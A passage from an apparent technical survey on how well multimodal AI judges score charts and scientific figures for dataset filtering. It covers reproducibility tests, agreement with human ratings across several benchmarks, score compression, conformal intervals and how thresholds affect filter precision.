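The model was good at noticing large features and counted fairly well. Its count of legend groups was off by about 0.15 on average. It was much worse at small details. If a team had used its answers to reject diagrams with missing tick marks, 63% of the rejected diagrams would have been fine. It also missed nearly every compression artefact, such as the blocky patches and halos in a heavily compressed JPEG. Rückert and colleagues suggest that these details may disappear when the model converts the image into tokens, the units it processes.

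The wording of the question made a large difference. When asked for a direct yes or no on whether all the axes had labels, the model found only 44 of the 283 diagrams with a missing label. When it could answer freely first and then summarise its answer as a yes or no, it found 198. Asking about one axis at a time also helped, even with a direct yes or no. The model then found 204 of the 234 missing labels on horizontal axes and 97 of the 123 on vertical axes. A rubric is therefore likely to work better if it asks about each label separately instead of whether "the chart is properly labelled".

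Newer judges probably do better, as these models are from 2025 or earlier. But the results are still relevant to existing datasets, because several teams in the previous section used GPT-4o, which also did poorly here. It found 146 of the 270 images with compression artefacts and wrongly flagged 132 others. On missing tick marks, its F1 was 48.2% for vertical axes and 35.6% for horizontal ones. Some of the errors may come from unclear definitions, since there is no standard rule for what counts as a compression artefact or a tick mark.

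### What "reproducible" means for a figure

In these rubrics, a figure is reproducible if someone could redraw it with common tools, such as the Python library Matplotlib. This differs from the scientific meaning, that other researchers can obtain the same result again, so even a chart of invented data can be reproducible.

The ChartCoder criterion covers both how easy the design is to draw and whether the chart supplies enough data to recreate it from scratch. A chart can do well on one and poorly on the other. A violin plot, which shows the distribution of a set of measurements as a smooth shape, takes a line or two of code to draw. But the image doesn't reveal the individual measurements, so a person redrawing it would have to trace the shape or make up data that fit. A judge could reasonably give this chart a high or a low score unless the rubric specifies whether the redrawn chart must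 have the same numbers or only the same look.

*From Charts to Code* (2025) defines a chart's programming complexity as the skill and amount of code needed to reproduce it, which a complex layout or custom functions can increase. Its filtering removed images that were too simple, whereas the ChartCoder rubric deducts points for complexity. A high reproducibility score isn't always desirable, because a team testing strong models may want charts that are hard to redraw.

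A judge scoring reproducibility guesses from the chart's appearance, which can be misleading. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *ChartVerse* that a visually dense chart isn't necessarily structurally difficult. A scatter plot with 10,000 points looks crowded but takes very little code if the data are available, while a sparse diagram with a few unusual shapes may take a lot.

### Testing it by redrawing the chart

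The direct test is to redraw the chart from code and compare the result with the original, as the *REChart* team did. The comparison is essential because code can run and still draw the wrong chart. When Zhao and colleagues gave their chart-to-code model a lower-resolution image encoder, its code ran 91.6% of the time, compared with 91.4% before. But GPT-4o's rating of how closely the new charts matched the originals fell from 74.0 to 70.3. Zhao and colleagues attribute this drop to the model misreading text and symbols.

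The *ChartVerse* team instead compare several redrawn versions with one another. They call their measure Rollout Posterior Entropy, where a rollout is one attempt by the model. It works as follows:

1. A small model, Qwen3-VL-2B-Thinking, writes code for the same chart eight times, with a randomness setting that makes the attempts vary.
2. A script runs all eight programs. $K$ is the number that produce an image.
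3. CLIP converts each of these images into a vector, and the vectors form the rows of a matrix $V$.
4. Subtracting the average vector from each row gives $V_c$. The matrix $G = V_c V_c^T$ then records how similarly each pair of images differs from the average.
5. Each singular value $\sigma_i$ of $G$ describes how much the images vary in one direction. Dividing it by the sum of them all gives its share, $p_i$.
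6. The score is the entropy of these shares, divided by $K$:

$$\text{RPE} = \frac{S}{K}, \qquad S = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log p_i.$$

The entropy is close to 0 when the images vary in only one way, because one share is then close to 1, and it is higher when they vary in many unrelated ways. Dividing by $K$ is meant to raise the score when some programs fail, which the team treats as another sign of difficulty. A high score therefore marks a chart that is hard or ambiguous for the model. The team wanted hard charts for training, so it kept those that scored at least 0.4.

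A team looking for charts that are easy to redraw might want to keep those with low scores instead, but a low score doesn't prove that the model redrew the chart correctly. The method never compares the new images with the original, so a model that makes the same mistake eight times gets a low score. The formula also ignores how large the differences are. If four attempts produce the same bar chart and the other four produce the same line chart, all the variation is in a single direction, so the score is 0 even though the model is evenly split between two readings of the chart.

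The printed formula also can't give a score above 0.4 with eight attempts, even with base-2 logarithms, yet the paper reports an average of 0.44 for its own dataset. The team's code presumably calculates something slightly different, so anyone who wants to use the 0.4 threshold should check the code first.

The test also takes far more computation than a single rating. Scoring about 4 million charts took 32 million model calls and three days on 64 A100 GPUs.

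### What a failed attempt shows

A chart may be impossible to redraw accurately because its lines overlap or its labels are missing. But an attempt can also fail because the model misread a clear label or wrote faulty code. ChartVerse shows how much the scores depend on the model by calculating them for a random sample of 10,000 charts with four versions of Qwen3-VL.

| Model | Average score | Programs that ran |
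|---|---|---|
| 2B Instruct | 0.48 | 63.2% |
| 2B Thinking | 0.41 | 88.6% |
| 4B Thinking | 0.35 | 93.3% |
| 8B Thinking | 0.32 | 96.1% |

The same charts scored as less complex as the model improved. With the 8B model, more than three quarters of them scored below 0.4, while the average for both 2B models was above 0.4. These results only support using the score to compare charts under one fixed model, although the paper describes it as a measure of intrinsic complexity that doesn't depend on the model. The team chose the 2B Thinking model partly because its scores were more spread out than those of the other two Thinking models, which made it easier to separate simple charts from complex ones.

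*REChart*, which sent failed charts to stronger models, gives similar evidence. About 80% of the charts that failed in the first round passed in a later one. Unless the judge was wrong about most of these passes, the first-round failures were usually due to the first model rather than the image.

Some failures are basic programming errors unrelated to the chart, such as a missing quotation mark. When Zhao and colleagues built their system on a general language model instead of one trained for code, the share of programs that ran fell from 91.4% to 80.6%, and many of the extra failures were of this kind. Results can also depend on how long the model reasons. Liu and colleagues tested several models on chart editing, where a model must recreate a chart from its image with some changes. More reasoning helped at first, but beyond some point it often made the results worse, as the model began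 to describe details that weren't in the chart.

A successful attempt to redraw a chart is more informative than a failed one. If the new chart matches the original, the original is reproducible, at least by the standard of the comparison. A failure counts against the image only if the model can usually redraw similar charts. To check this, a team can run the same test on charts for which it already has working code. If the model fails on 20% of those and on 25% of the figures collected from papers, most of the failures on the papers' figures probably reflect the model's limits. It also helps to record crashes separately from wrong drawings, and to have a person try some of the charts on which every model failed.

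### Do the judge's guesses match the test?

No published study appears to compare a judge's reproducibility scores with how often models succeed in redrawing the same charts. The closest is an experiment in *ChartVerse* on choosing difficult charts. *ChartVerse* selected 100,000 samples from the same pool by each of three measures: a judge's view of visual complexity, the complexity of the chart's code, and Rollout Posterior Entropy. It then tested Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct on 500 samples. The model failed on 21.1% of those chosen by the judge, 23.5% of those chosen by code complexity, and 27.6% of those chosen by entropy.

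This suggests that repeatedly trying to redraw an image can reveal difficulty that a judge misses when it only views the image. But the judge was rating visual complexity rather than reproducibility, and elsewhere in the paper a failure means a wrong answer to a question about a chart, not a bad reconstruction.

It would be fairly easy to test directly whether a judge can predict reproducibility. A team could have the judge score several hundred charts, have two or three strong models try to redraw each one, and ask people to check the results. If the models succeeded much more often on high-scoring charts than on low-scoring ones, the judge could replace the slower test. Until someone runs this comparison, a judge's reproducibility score is best treated as an untested guess about how hard the chart would be to redraw.

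## How closely do model scores agree with human ratings?

Published correlations between multimodal judges and human raters range from −0.26 to 0.94. Good zero-shot judges usually reach 0.4 to 0.6 when they rate a chart or figure without a reference version, as most dataset filters require. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a judge at that level orders 63% to 70% of image pairs the same way people do, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of the remaining variation in correlations probably comes from how researchers chose the images and collected the human ratings.

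### Published computer science figures

Deng and colleagues released 7,609 figures from papers at four computer science conferences, and trained annotators rated 6,308 of them. A dozen models then scored 1,200 of the rated figures in 29 runs. Each run followed one of three protocols:

- **Direct** uses one call. The model sees the figure, its caption and up to two short passages that cite it, and returns all the scores together.
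- **Sidecar** also uses one call, but adds the output of text-recognition software and simple measurements such as blur.
- **SFQ-Agent** uses three calls. One examines the image and sets the clarity and layout scores. Another reads only the text and notes omissions and doubtful claims. The last call compares the two reports and scores how well the caption and the citing passages fit the figure.

After the three calls, a short program applies fixed rules. It leaves the clarity and layout scores unchanged and limits the caption score to 6 if the text call reports that the caption omits something essential. For misleading risk, where a higher score means less risk, the program starts from the midpoint of a range supplied by the image call, such as 7 to 8. It then limits the score to 6.5 if the text call reports a moderate problem or 4.5 if it reports a severe one, and lowers it to 2 for a contradiction.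 Because the text call does not receive the image, a mismatch that appears only when the image and text are compared can lower the caption score but not the misleading-risk score.

The table gives the mean absolute error and rank correlation against the annotators' average for eight of the models.

| Judge | Error, Direct | Correlation, Direct | Error, SFQ-Agent | Correlation, SFQ-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
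| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.448 | 0.565 | 0.418 | 0.598 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.443 | 0.582 | 0.424 | 0.588 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.464 | 0.532 | 0.440 | 0.560 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.478 | 0.518 | 0.456 | 0.542 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.486 | 0.512 | 0.462 | 0.532 |
| Qwen-VL-Max (with Qwen-Plus for text in SFQ-Agent) | 0.520 | 0.416 | 0.511 | 0.519 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 0.609 | 0.570 | Not run | Not run |
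| GLM-4.6V | 0.662 | 0.438 | 0.574 | 0.508 |
| Always guessing 8.13 | 0.565 | None | 0.565 | None |

SFQ-Agent did better than Direct for every model tested with both, but the gains were mostly small and it needs three times as many calls. The best SFQ-Agent run's error was only 0.025 points lower than the best Direct run's, and the paper doesn't claim that this gap is statistically significant. Sidecar may be a better choice for a large pool. It reduced the error for all nine models tested with it, and it gave GPT-5.6-Sol about 40% of the improvement from SFQ-Agent with only one call.

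GLM-4.6V and Doubao had larger errors than guessing the same score for every figure would give. But Doubao ranked the figures slightly better than GPT-5.6-Sol did under Direct. Doubao's scores were only 0.12 points too low on average, so scoring too low explains little of its error. The error more likely came from its scores being more spread out than the annotators' averages. That would hurt a filter with a fixed threshold copied from the human scale, but not one that keeps the top 5%.

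The overall score averages several criteria, but a filter may need only one or two of them, so the next table compares errors on each criterion. The human column shows the typical distance between one annotator's rating and the average of the other annotators' ratings.

| Criterion | Always guessing the mean | One annotator | GPT-5.6-Sol, SFQ-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual clarity | 0.572 | 0.87 | Not given |
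| Layout | 0.404 | 0.62 | Not given |
| Fit with the caption | 1.092 | 1.50 | 0.892 |
| Fit with the citing passages | 0.989 | 0.88 | 0.896 |
| Misleading risk | 0.778 | 1.12 | 0.678 |
| Overall | 0.565 | 0.70 | 0.418 |

The judge's error is 26% lower than that of a constant guess for the overall score, which benefits from averaging, but only 9% to 18% lower for the three individual criteria with published results.

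Clarity and layout are the criteria most relevant to a readability filter, but the main comparison doesn't give separate errors for them. In a smaller test on 120 figures, GPT-5.6-Sol's errors under SFQ-Agent were 0.578 for clarity and 0.582 for layout, no better than the errors of constant guesses on the 1,200 figures. This isn't a fair comparison because the samples differ. The judge's overall error was also much higher on the 120 figures, at 0.746, perhaps because it had no text-recognition output or extended reasoning, or because the figures were harder to score. Still, the paper offers no good evidence that a zero-shot judge can score clarity more accurately than a constant guess.

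The same test gives some support for having the model score the image before it reads the caption. GPT-5.6-Sol's error on clarity rose from 0.578 to 0.928 in another setup, which let it revise its clarity scores after reading the text. The setups differed in other ways too, so the caption may not account for the whole increase.

People also found some criteria hard to agree on. Two annotators came within one point of each other 76.6% of the time on clarity, but only 52.5% on fit with the caption. Many of the caption disagreements were about omissions. For example, one caption described a figure with six histograms as showing statistics about the data, but didn't name the six panels. The annotators gave it 8, 6 and 5. A judge can't match all three scores, and their average of 6.3 doesn't show that the annotators were applying different standards.

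### Charts and dashboards from the web

The conference figures had all passed peer review. *VISJUDGE-BENCH* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a more varied pool of 3,090 visualisations from web searches, including searches for terms such as "confusing" and "cluttered". About a third are single charts, a third groups of charts, and a third dashboards.

Each image received scores from 1 to 5 on data fidelity, readability, how well it reveals insights, design style, composition and colour. The original ratings came from 603 crowd workers with at least a bachelor's degree, three per image, although the paper describes the labels as expert ratings. Three visualisation experts then reviewed every image and could remove or change suspicious scores. They kept all the original ratings for nearly 73% of the images.

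Xie and colleagues tested 12 zero-shot judges on 648 images, without reference versions or source data. They ran each judge three times and averaged its scores. They also trained their own judge, VisJudge. The table shows Pearson correlations for VisJudge and six of the zero-shot judges.

| Judge | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error | Correlation, overall | Correlation, readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
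| GPT-5 | 0.553 | 0.486 | 0.428 | 0.439 |
| GPT-4o | 0.610 | 0.577 | 0.482 | 0.539 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.622 | 0.603 | 0.465 | 0.550 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.662 | 0.677 | 0.265 | 0.379 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.702 | 0.762 | 0.440 | 0.479 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.847 | 1.045 | 0.341 | 0.352 |
| VisJudge, trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.421 | 0.286 | 0.687 | 0.628 |

Of the zero-shot judges, GPT-5 had the smallest error, but GPT-4o had the highest correlation with human ratings. This is largely because GPT-4o was more lenient, with an average score of 3.53, compared with 3.36 for GPT-5 and 3.13 for humans. Mean squared error includes the square of the gap between the model and human averages, which adds about 0.05 for GPT-5 and 0.16 for GPT-4o. Without it, GPT-4o's squared error would be about 0.42 and GPT-5's about 0.43, so GPT-4o would be slightly ahead on both measures.

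The human scores in the test set have a standard deviation of 0.72, so always guessing their mean gives an average squared error of 0.72², or about 0.52. GPT-5 did slightly better than this guess, and the other 11 zero-shot judges did worse.

Even the correlations look less impressive once image type is taken into account. Dashboards had an average human score of 3.56, compared with about 2.91 for single charts and groups of charts. A rule that gave every dashboard 3.56 and everything else 2.91, without assessing quality, would have a correlation of about 0.42 with the human scores, almost the same as GPT-5's. Its squared error would be about 0.43, lower than that of any zero-shot judge. The comparison of errors is a little unfair, because the rule uses averages from the human ratings, which a zero-shot judge doesn't have. But a judge could reach the same correlation without those averages,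 by giving all dashboards one score and everything else any lower score.

VisJudge's correlation with human scores was 0.687 overall but lower within each type of image: 0.577 for single charts, 0.565 for groups of charts and 0.375 for dashboards. A team that filters only single charts therefore needs the single-chart figure. Some zero-shot judges did very badly on parts of the dashboard task. For example, GPT-5's scores for data fidelity on dashboards had almost no correlation with the human scores (−0.013).

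Xie and colleagues fine-tuned VisJudge on 2,163 of the rated images, using reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the human ones and replies in the right format. This halved the error of the original 7-billion-parameter model and doubled its correlation with the human scores. The same method reduced the errors of three other small models by 32% to 40%.

Part of the gain may come from learning the habits of this particular group of raters, since the training and test labels came from the same process. But the judge also helped on another task, giving feedback to a system that writes plotting code. Its feedback raised the charts' quality scores by an average of 6.07 points out of 100 across seven code-writing models, while feedback from the original 7B model lowered them by 2.39 points.

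The human ceiling is less clear here than for the conference figures. A typical crowd worker's ratings differed from the final ratings by 0.55 to 0.59 points, depending on the type of image. If that range refers to overall scores, GPT-5's error of 0.553 was about the same as one worker's. But the workers had an advantage because their own ratings helped determine the final scores.

### Screenshots and generated images

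Agreement varies far more in studies of other images, where judges usually assess whether an image does what someone asked for.

*Modality Maturity Index* (Patel, Hupkes and Strader, 2026) tested whether AI systems responded correctly to requests for text, images, audio and video. Gemini 3 Flash judged 415 generated images against human-written rubrics for each request. Human annotators marked the images correct or incorrect without seeing the rubrics. The researchers recorded Gemini's verdict as "correct" only if Gemini found that the image fully met every criterion. Gemini and the human agreed on 66.5% of the images, with a Scott's pi of 0.28.

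That strict rule for combining the criteria accounted for little of the disagreement. Across all output types, agreement was 70.8%, and the best alternative rule raised it only to 73.2%. Patel and colleagues then examined a small sample of disagreements in each direction. Outputs that the judge rejected but the human accepted were usually valid responses that the rubric hadn't allowed for. Those that the judge accepted but the human rejected were often image or video edits that had strayed too far from the original, even though the judge had access to it.

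*EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to score AI agents' work on office tasks. For slides, web pages, PDFs and spreadsheets, the judge saw screenshots or page images. On 24 of these visual items, its rank correlation with human scores was −0.26, so it tended to give lower scores to work that people preferred. Its average score was also much lower, at 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.67 for the human raters. On 24 text items, the same model's correlation was 0.79, and its average was nearly the same as the human average.

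GPT-5.4 scored 1,428 visual items, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.87 with Sonnet's. Two models can agree closely because they make the same mistakes, so Zhong and colleagues needed the human scores to discover that the visual judge was unreliable.

The highest correlation comes from *Presence Is Not Faithfulness* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026), which studied how image generators handle figures of speech. If a prompt describes an island shaped like a fat dragon, for example, the picture should show an island and no actual dragon. GPT-5.5 judged each image by answering four multiple-choice questions, each with four options ordered from most to least faithful. The questions covered whether the intended subject was there, whether the figure of speech had turned into a real object, whether the scene made sense, and whether the meaning came across. Twelve people answered the same questions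 about 30 images, and GPT-5.5's total scores had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the average human scores.

| Study | Judge | Object judged | Items | Human labels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | GPT-5.6-Sol, three calls | Published figure with its text | 1,200 | Average of at least three annotators | Rank correlation 0.60 |
| Xie and colleagues | GPT-5, zero-shot | Chart or dashboard alone | 648 | Three crowd ratings, reviewed by experts | Pearson correlation 0.43 |
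| Xie and colleagues | VisJudge, trained | Chart or dashboard alone | 648 | Three crowd ratings, reviewed by experts | Pearson correlation 0.69 |
| Patel and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | Generated image with its request and rubric | 415 | Verdict without the rubric | 66.5%, Scott's pi 0.28 |
| Zhong and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Screenshots of office work | 24 | Human scores | Rank correlation −0.26 |
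| Ma and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | Generated image with four questions | 30 | Average of 12 raters | Rank correlation 0.94 |

### How a narrow range of quality lowers correlation

A judge can make errors of the same size on two pools and still have a much lower correlation with human scores on one of them. For example, a judge might score eight figures, each exactly one point away from the human score.

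| Figure | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Judge's score | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 9 |

Across all eight figures, the rank correlation is 0.88. The judge easily separates the four bad figures from the four good ones, and a threshold of 5 gives the same decisions as the human scores. Among the good figures alone, E to H, the rank correlation falls to 0.45. The judge is no less accurate on these figures, but they differ by only a few points, so one-point errors have a large effect on the ranking. The top two are G and H by the human scores, but F and H by the judge's.

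A single bad figure can hide this problem. Adding A back to E to H raises the rank correlation to 0.74 and the Pearson correlation to 0.96, even though the judge orders the good figures just as poorly as before.

In a simple model, the judge's score is the true quality plus a random error unrelated to it. If $\sigma_q$ is the standard deviation of quality in the pool and $\sigma_e$ is that of the errors, the expected Pearson correlation is

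$$r = \frac{\sigma_q}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}}.$$

With $\sigma_e = 1$, the correlation is 0.93 in a varied pool with $\sigma_q = 2.5$ and 0.57 in a pool with $\sigma_q = 0.7$. The conference figures in *SciFigQual-Bench* have a standard deviation of roughly 0.7, judging by the error of a constant guess. A judge might therefore do noticeably better on a raw candidate pool that still includes blurred, cropped or broken figures. But much of that improvement would come from catching obvious failures, some of which simple rules could also catch.

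The same effect applies to agreement between human annotators. Of the five criteria for the conference figures, layout was the one on which annotators most often came within one point of each other (84.8%). But it also had the lowest Krippendorff's alpha (0.42), because nearly all the figures had good layouts.

### Averages, references and narrow questions

The number of human raters also affects the correlation. If $R_1$ is the reliability of one rater's scores, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of $k$ raters:

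$$R_k = \frac{k R_1}{1 + (k - 1) R_1}.$$

In the study by Ma and colleagues, a single rater's scores had a reliability of 0.784, so the average of 12 raters' scores had a reliability of 0.978. A judge whose scores had a correlation of 0.94 with that average would have a correlation of about 0.84 with a single rater's scores. The 0.94 is the better estimate of how well the judge tracks the group's opinion, but it couldn't have been obtained from a study with one rater per image.

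Noisy labels also limit the correlation, since even a perfect judge can't be expected to exceed the square root of the labels' reliability. For the conference figures, alpha for the overall score was 0.51. If we treat that as the reliability of one annotator, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.76, and the limit is about 0.87. With 12 annotators per figure instead of three, the best judge's correlation would probably have risen from 0.60 to about 0.66. Label noise therefore explains only a small part of the gap between 0.60 and 0.94.

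The wording of the task probably explains more. Ma and colleagues asked the judge and the human raters the same four multiple-choice questions about things that are mostly visible. A rating for the overall quality of a chart leaves much more room for different standards. The human annotators in the *Modality Maturity Index* study didn't see the rubric that the judge applied, so some of the disagreement was almost inevitable.

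*VISJUDGE-BENCH* gives a cleaner comparison, because the judges, images and raters stay the same and only the criterion changes. GPT-4o's correlation with human ratings was 0.54 for readability and 0.28 for composition, and Claude 4 Sonnet's was 0.55 and 0.16. It seems easier for a judge to agree with people about whether a chart is readable than about whether its parts are well balanced. This is encouraging for readability filters, though 0.55 is modest and some of that correlation may again come from the difference between dashboards and other charts.

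A reference can further narrow what the judge has to decide. *GENIUS* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses Gemini 3 Pro to check whether generated images follow unusual rules, such as a symbol that stands for rain. People wrote a hint for each test case describing what a correct image should contain, because the researchers considered the model's own interpretation unreliable. The judge then only has to compare the image with the hint and give 0, 1 or 2 points. Figures collected from papers come without such hints, so high agreement on this kind of task is little evidence that a model would filter them well.

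The failed edits in the study by Patel and colleagues show that a reference doesn't guarantee agreement either. None of these studies ran the same judge on the same images with and without a reference, which would be the best way to measure how much the reference helps.

### How much a small sample can tell

Two of the most striking results come from very small samples. If the items are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of −0.26 on 24 visual items runs from about −0.60 to 0.16, so the judge's scores may be unrelated to the human scores rather than negatively related. The interval for the 24 text items runs from 0.57 to 0.91, so the gap between text and visual items is unlikely to be due to chance.

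The confidence interval for the correlation on the 30 images with 12 raters is 0.87 to 0.97. High correlations can be estimated fairly precisely even from small samples, so the larger uncertainty is whether 30 images represent the rest of the benchmark. For the 1,200 conference figures, the interval is 0.56 to 0.63, or somewhat wider because many figures come from the same papers. A team can check its own judge with fewer images. With 200 rated images and a correlation of 0.6, the interval would be 0.50 to 0.68, precise enough to tell a useful judge from a worthless one.

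### Do newer judges agree better?

The 2024 benchmark *MLLM-as-a-Judge* is still often cited for how well multimodal models match human ratings, but it is now mainly of historical interest. It tested models such as GPT-4V on grading answers rather than images, and models have improved at reading charts and small text in the two years since.

That improvement hasn't led to steadily better agreement on image quality. In *VISJUDGE-BENCH*, Claude 4 Sonnet's scores correlated more strongly with human ratings than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, at 0.465 compared with 0.395. But GPT-5 had a lower correlation than GPT-4o, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.265, was well below the older and smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash, at 0.395. A model can get better at reading charts without agreeing more with people about what makes a chart good. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 2.33 to a chart that people rated 3.56, because the chart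 had two vertical axes. Many visualisation experts also advise against two axes, so the low score may reflect a stricter standard more than a failure to read the chart.

The 2026 results for the conference figures are a little more favourable. The two best judges, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, were among the newest in the comparison, but the differences were small. Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from 2025, came within 0.01 of Claude Sonnet 5 on error and correlation in the two protocols that tested both models.

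The gap between GPT-5's correlation of 0.43 on web visualisations and GPT-5.6-Sol's 0.60 on conference figures could exaggerate or understate the progress, because the images, criteria, raters and type of correlation all differ. A fair test requires running old and new judges on the same rated images. A team that already has a few hundred human ratings needs only a few hundred calls to repeat that test with each new model.

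## What happens when an imperfect score becomes a keep-or-drop rule?

A threshold turns a score that may be off by a point or two into a decision about whether an image stays in the dataset. The judge's average error is a poor guide to how many of these decisions will be wrong. How often it gives bad images a passing score matters more, and current judges do this often.

### Compressed scores

*VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tests three judges on 5,717 items from the *MLLM-as-a-Judge* benchmark. Each item is a model's answer to a question about an image, and one person had rated each answer from 1 to 5. The judges rated the same answers, all with the same prompt. Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B, an open model from Microsoft, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash were zero-shot judges. The third, LLaVA-Critic-7B, is a small open model trained for judging.

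The judges matched the human rating exactly on 32% to 34% of the items and missed it by two points or more on 24% to 30%. Their Pearson correlations with the human ratings were 0.30 for Phi-4, 0.40 for LLaVA-Critic and 0.46 for Gemini. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, the judges would order 60% to 65% of pairs the way people do, so "can rank" in the title slightly overstates their ability.

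The table shows the average score that each judge gave to the answers at each human rating.

| Human rating | Items | LLaVA-Critic | Phi-4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 641 | 2.73 | 2.98 | 1.89 |
| 2 | 707 | 3.21 | 3.13 | 2.43 |
| 3 | 1,263 | 3.79 | 3.34 | 3.23 |
| 4 | 1,791 | 4.10 | 3.65 | 3.85 |
| 5 | 1,314 | 4.26 | 3.96 | 4.13 |

All three judges scored the worst answers too high, by 0.89 to 1.98 points, and the best ones too low, by 0.74 to 1.04 points. Phi-4's average over all the items was only 0.08 points too high because the errors at the two ends nearly cancelled out. A four-point difference on the human scale shrank to about one point on Phi-4's.

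This compression alone doesn't harm a ranking, because the averages in every column still rise from top to bottom. But a threshold of 3 would drop the 1s and 2s on the human scale, while LLaVA-Critic's average for answers that people rated 2 is above 3. LLaVA-Critic gave at least a 3 to 54% of the answers that people rated 1 and 71% of those they rated 2, compared with 23% and 37% for Gemini.

A team that knew about the compression could raise its threshold, but it would have few thresholds to choose from. LLaVA-Critic gives whole-number scores, and its averages for answers rated 4 and 5 are only 0.16 points apart. Random errors also do more damage on a compressed scale, because a one-point error is larger than the real difference in score between a mediocre answer and an excellent one.

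Some of the apparent compression must come from the labels. If one hurried rater gives a 1 to an answer that deserves a 3, a judge that gives it a 3 seems to overscore by two points. An answer rated 1 also can't be underscored, so any error on it must be upwards. A second human rater would probably show a milder version of the same pattern. But the labels can't explain the differences between the judges, such as Phi-4 overscoring the worst answers by more than twice as much as Gemini did.

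### How far off can one score be?

Kumar and colleagues also measured how uncertain each individual score was. They used conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a single predicted score into an interval that should contain the human rating. Its simplest version works like this:

1. Collect items with human ratings. Use some of them to fit a predictor $f$, and set aside the other $n$ as a calibration set.
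2. For each calibration item, predict the human rating, $\hat{y}_i = f(x_i)$. Here $x_i$ lists the log-probabilities that the judge assigned to the scores 1 to 5 just before it printed one of them.
3. Record the size of each error, $s_i = |y_i - \hat{y}_i|$, where $y_i$ is the human rating.
4. Choose an acceptable miss rate $\alpha$, such as 10%, and let $\hat{q}$ be the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest error. With 99 calibration items, this is the 90th smallest.
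5. For a new item, report the prediction plus or minus $\hat{q}$.

In symbols, the interval and its guarantee are

$$C(x) = [\hat{y} - \hat{q},\ \hat{y} + \hat{q}], \qquad P\big(y \in C(x)\big) \geq 1 - \alpha.$$

The guarantee requires only that the new item and the calibration items are exchangeable, which they are if all of them are random draws from the same pool. The new item's error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places when the errors are ranked by size, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. The errors don't have to follow a bell curve, and the guarantee holds even for a bad judge, though its intervals will be wide.

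For their main results, Kumar and colleagues used a more flexible version called R2CCP, in which a small neural network estimates how likely each rating is. The table gives average interval widths for LLaVA-Critic at 90% coverage. The widest possible interval, from 1 to 5, has a width of 4.

| Items | Human labels | Pearson correlation | Interval width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers about image aesthetics (AesBench) | One rater | 0.402 | 2.08 |
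| Answers about charts (ChartQA) | One rater | 0.507 | 3.08 |
| Answers about infographics (InfographicsVQA) | One rater | 0.411 | 3.50 |
| All 14 kinds of answers | One rater | 0.402 | 3.05 |
| Image captions (Polaris) | Average of three or more raters | 0.906 | 0.68 |

An interval of width 3.05 is close to useless. About 89% of all human ratings were between 2 and 5, so answering "2 to 5" for every item, without looking at the judge's scores, would give nearly the same coverage with a width of 3. Gemini's intervals were a little narrower, averaging 2.85.

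The chart answers had the highest correlation of the 14 kinds but still had wide intervals. As with the pools of figures discussed earlier, a wider spread of quality raises correlation even when the errors stay the same size. Answers about charts are often plainly right or plainly wrong, so a judge can separate many of them and still make large errors. A narrow interval doesn't prove that a judge is useful either. Answers about Wikipedia images had fairly narrow intervals, at 2.38, but a correlation of only 0.16, probably because their ratings varied less.

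Kumar and colleagues attribute the much narrower intervals for captions to a well-defined task and cleaner labels. Both changed at once, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. The results also depended on the judge. Even with the cleaner labels, Phi-4 had a correlation of 0.13 and an interval width of 3.60 on a sample of 924 captions from the same set.

They also tried combining judges. Feeding the log-probabilities from all three into one predictor gave a width of 3.14, worse than the 2.85 from Gemini alone. Combining only Gemini's and LLaVA-Critic's gave 3.02. They attribute this to the weaker judges adding more noise than information, given only about 2,900 calibration items. The result applies to pooling token probabilities and doesn't rule out gains from averaging scores or taking votes.

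All of these items are answers or captions, not images rated on their own, so the widths can't be carried over to a readability filter. The widths for charts might also be narrower with several raters per item. But the method works for any judge that reports token probabilities, so a team could measure the widths for its own images.

### From pass rates to precision

The effect of a filter depends on three numbers: the share of the candidate pool that is good, $\pi$, the pass rate for good images, $g$, and the pass rate for bad images, $b$. Good images that pass make up $\pi g$ of the pool, and bad images that pass make up $(1-\pi)b$. Filter precision is therefore

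$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi g}{\pi g + (1-\pi) b}.$$

Suppose a pool has 1,000 images, of which 700 are good, and the filter passes 95% of the good ones and 60% of the bad ones. It keeps 665 good images and 180 bad ones, so about 21% of the kept images are bad, down from 30% in the original pool. Removing 120 bad images took 1,000 judgments, and the filter also discarded 35 good images.

It is easier to see what drives the result if the formula is written in odds, the number of good images for each bad one:

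$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{g}{b}.$$

The filter in the example multiplies the odds that an image is good by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. To reach 95% precision from the same pool, it would need to multiply them by about 8, which means passing fewer than 12% of the bad images instead of 60%. Raising the pass rate for good images from 95% to 100% would hardly help.

The composition of the pool matters just as much. The same filter lets through most of the images it should catch, yet its precision is almost 97% in a pool that is already 95% good, compared with 28% in a pool that is 20% good.

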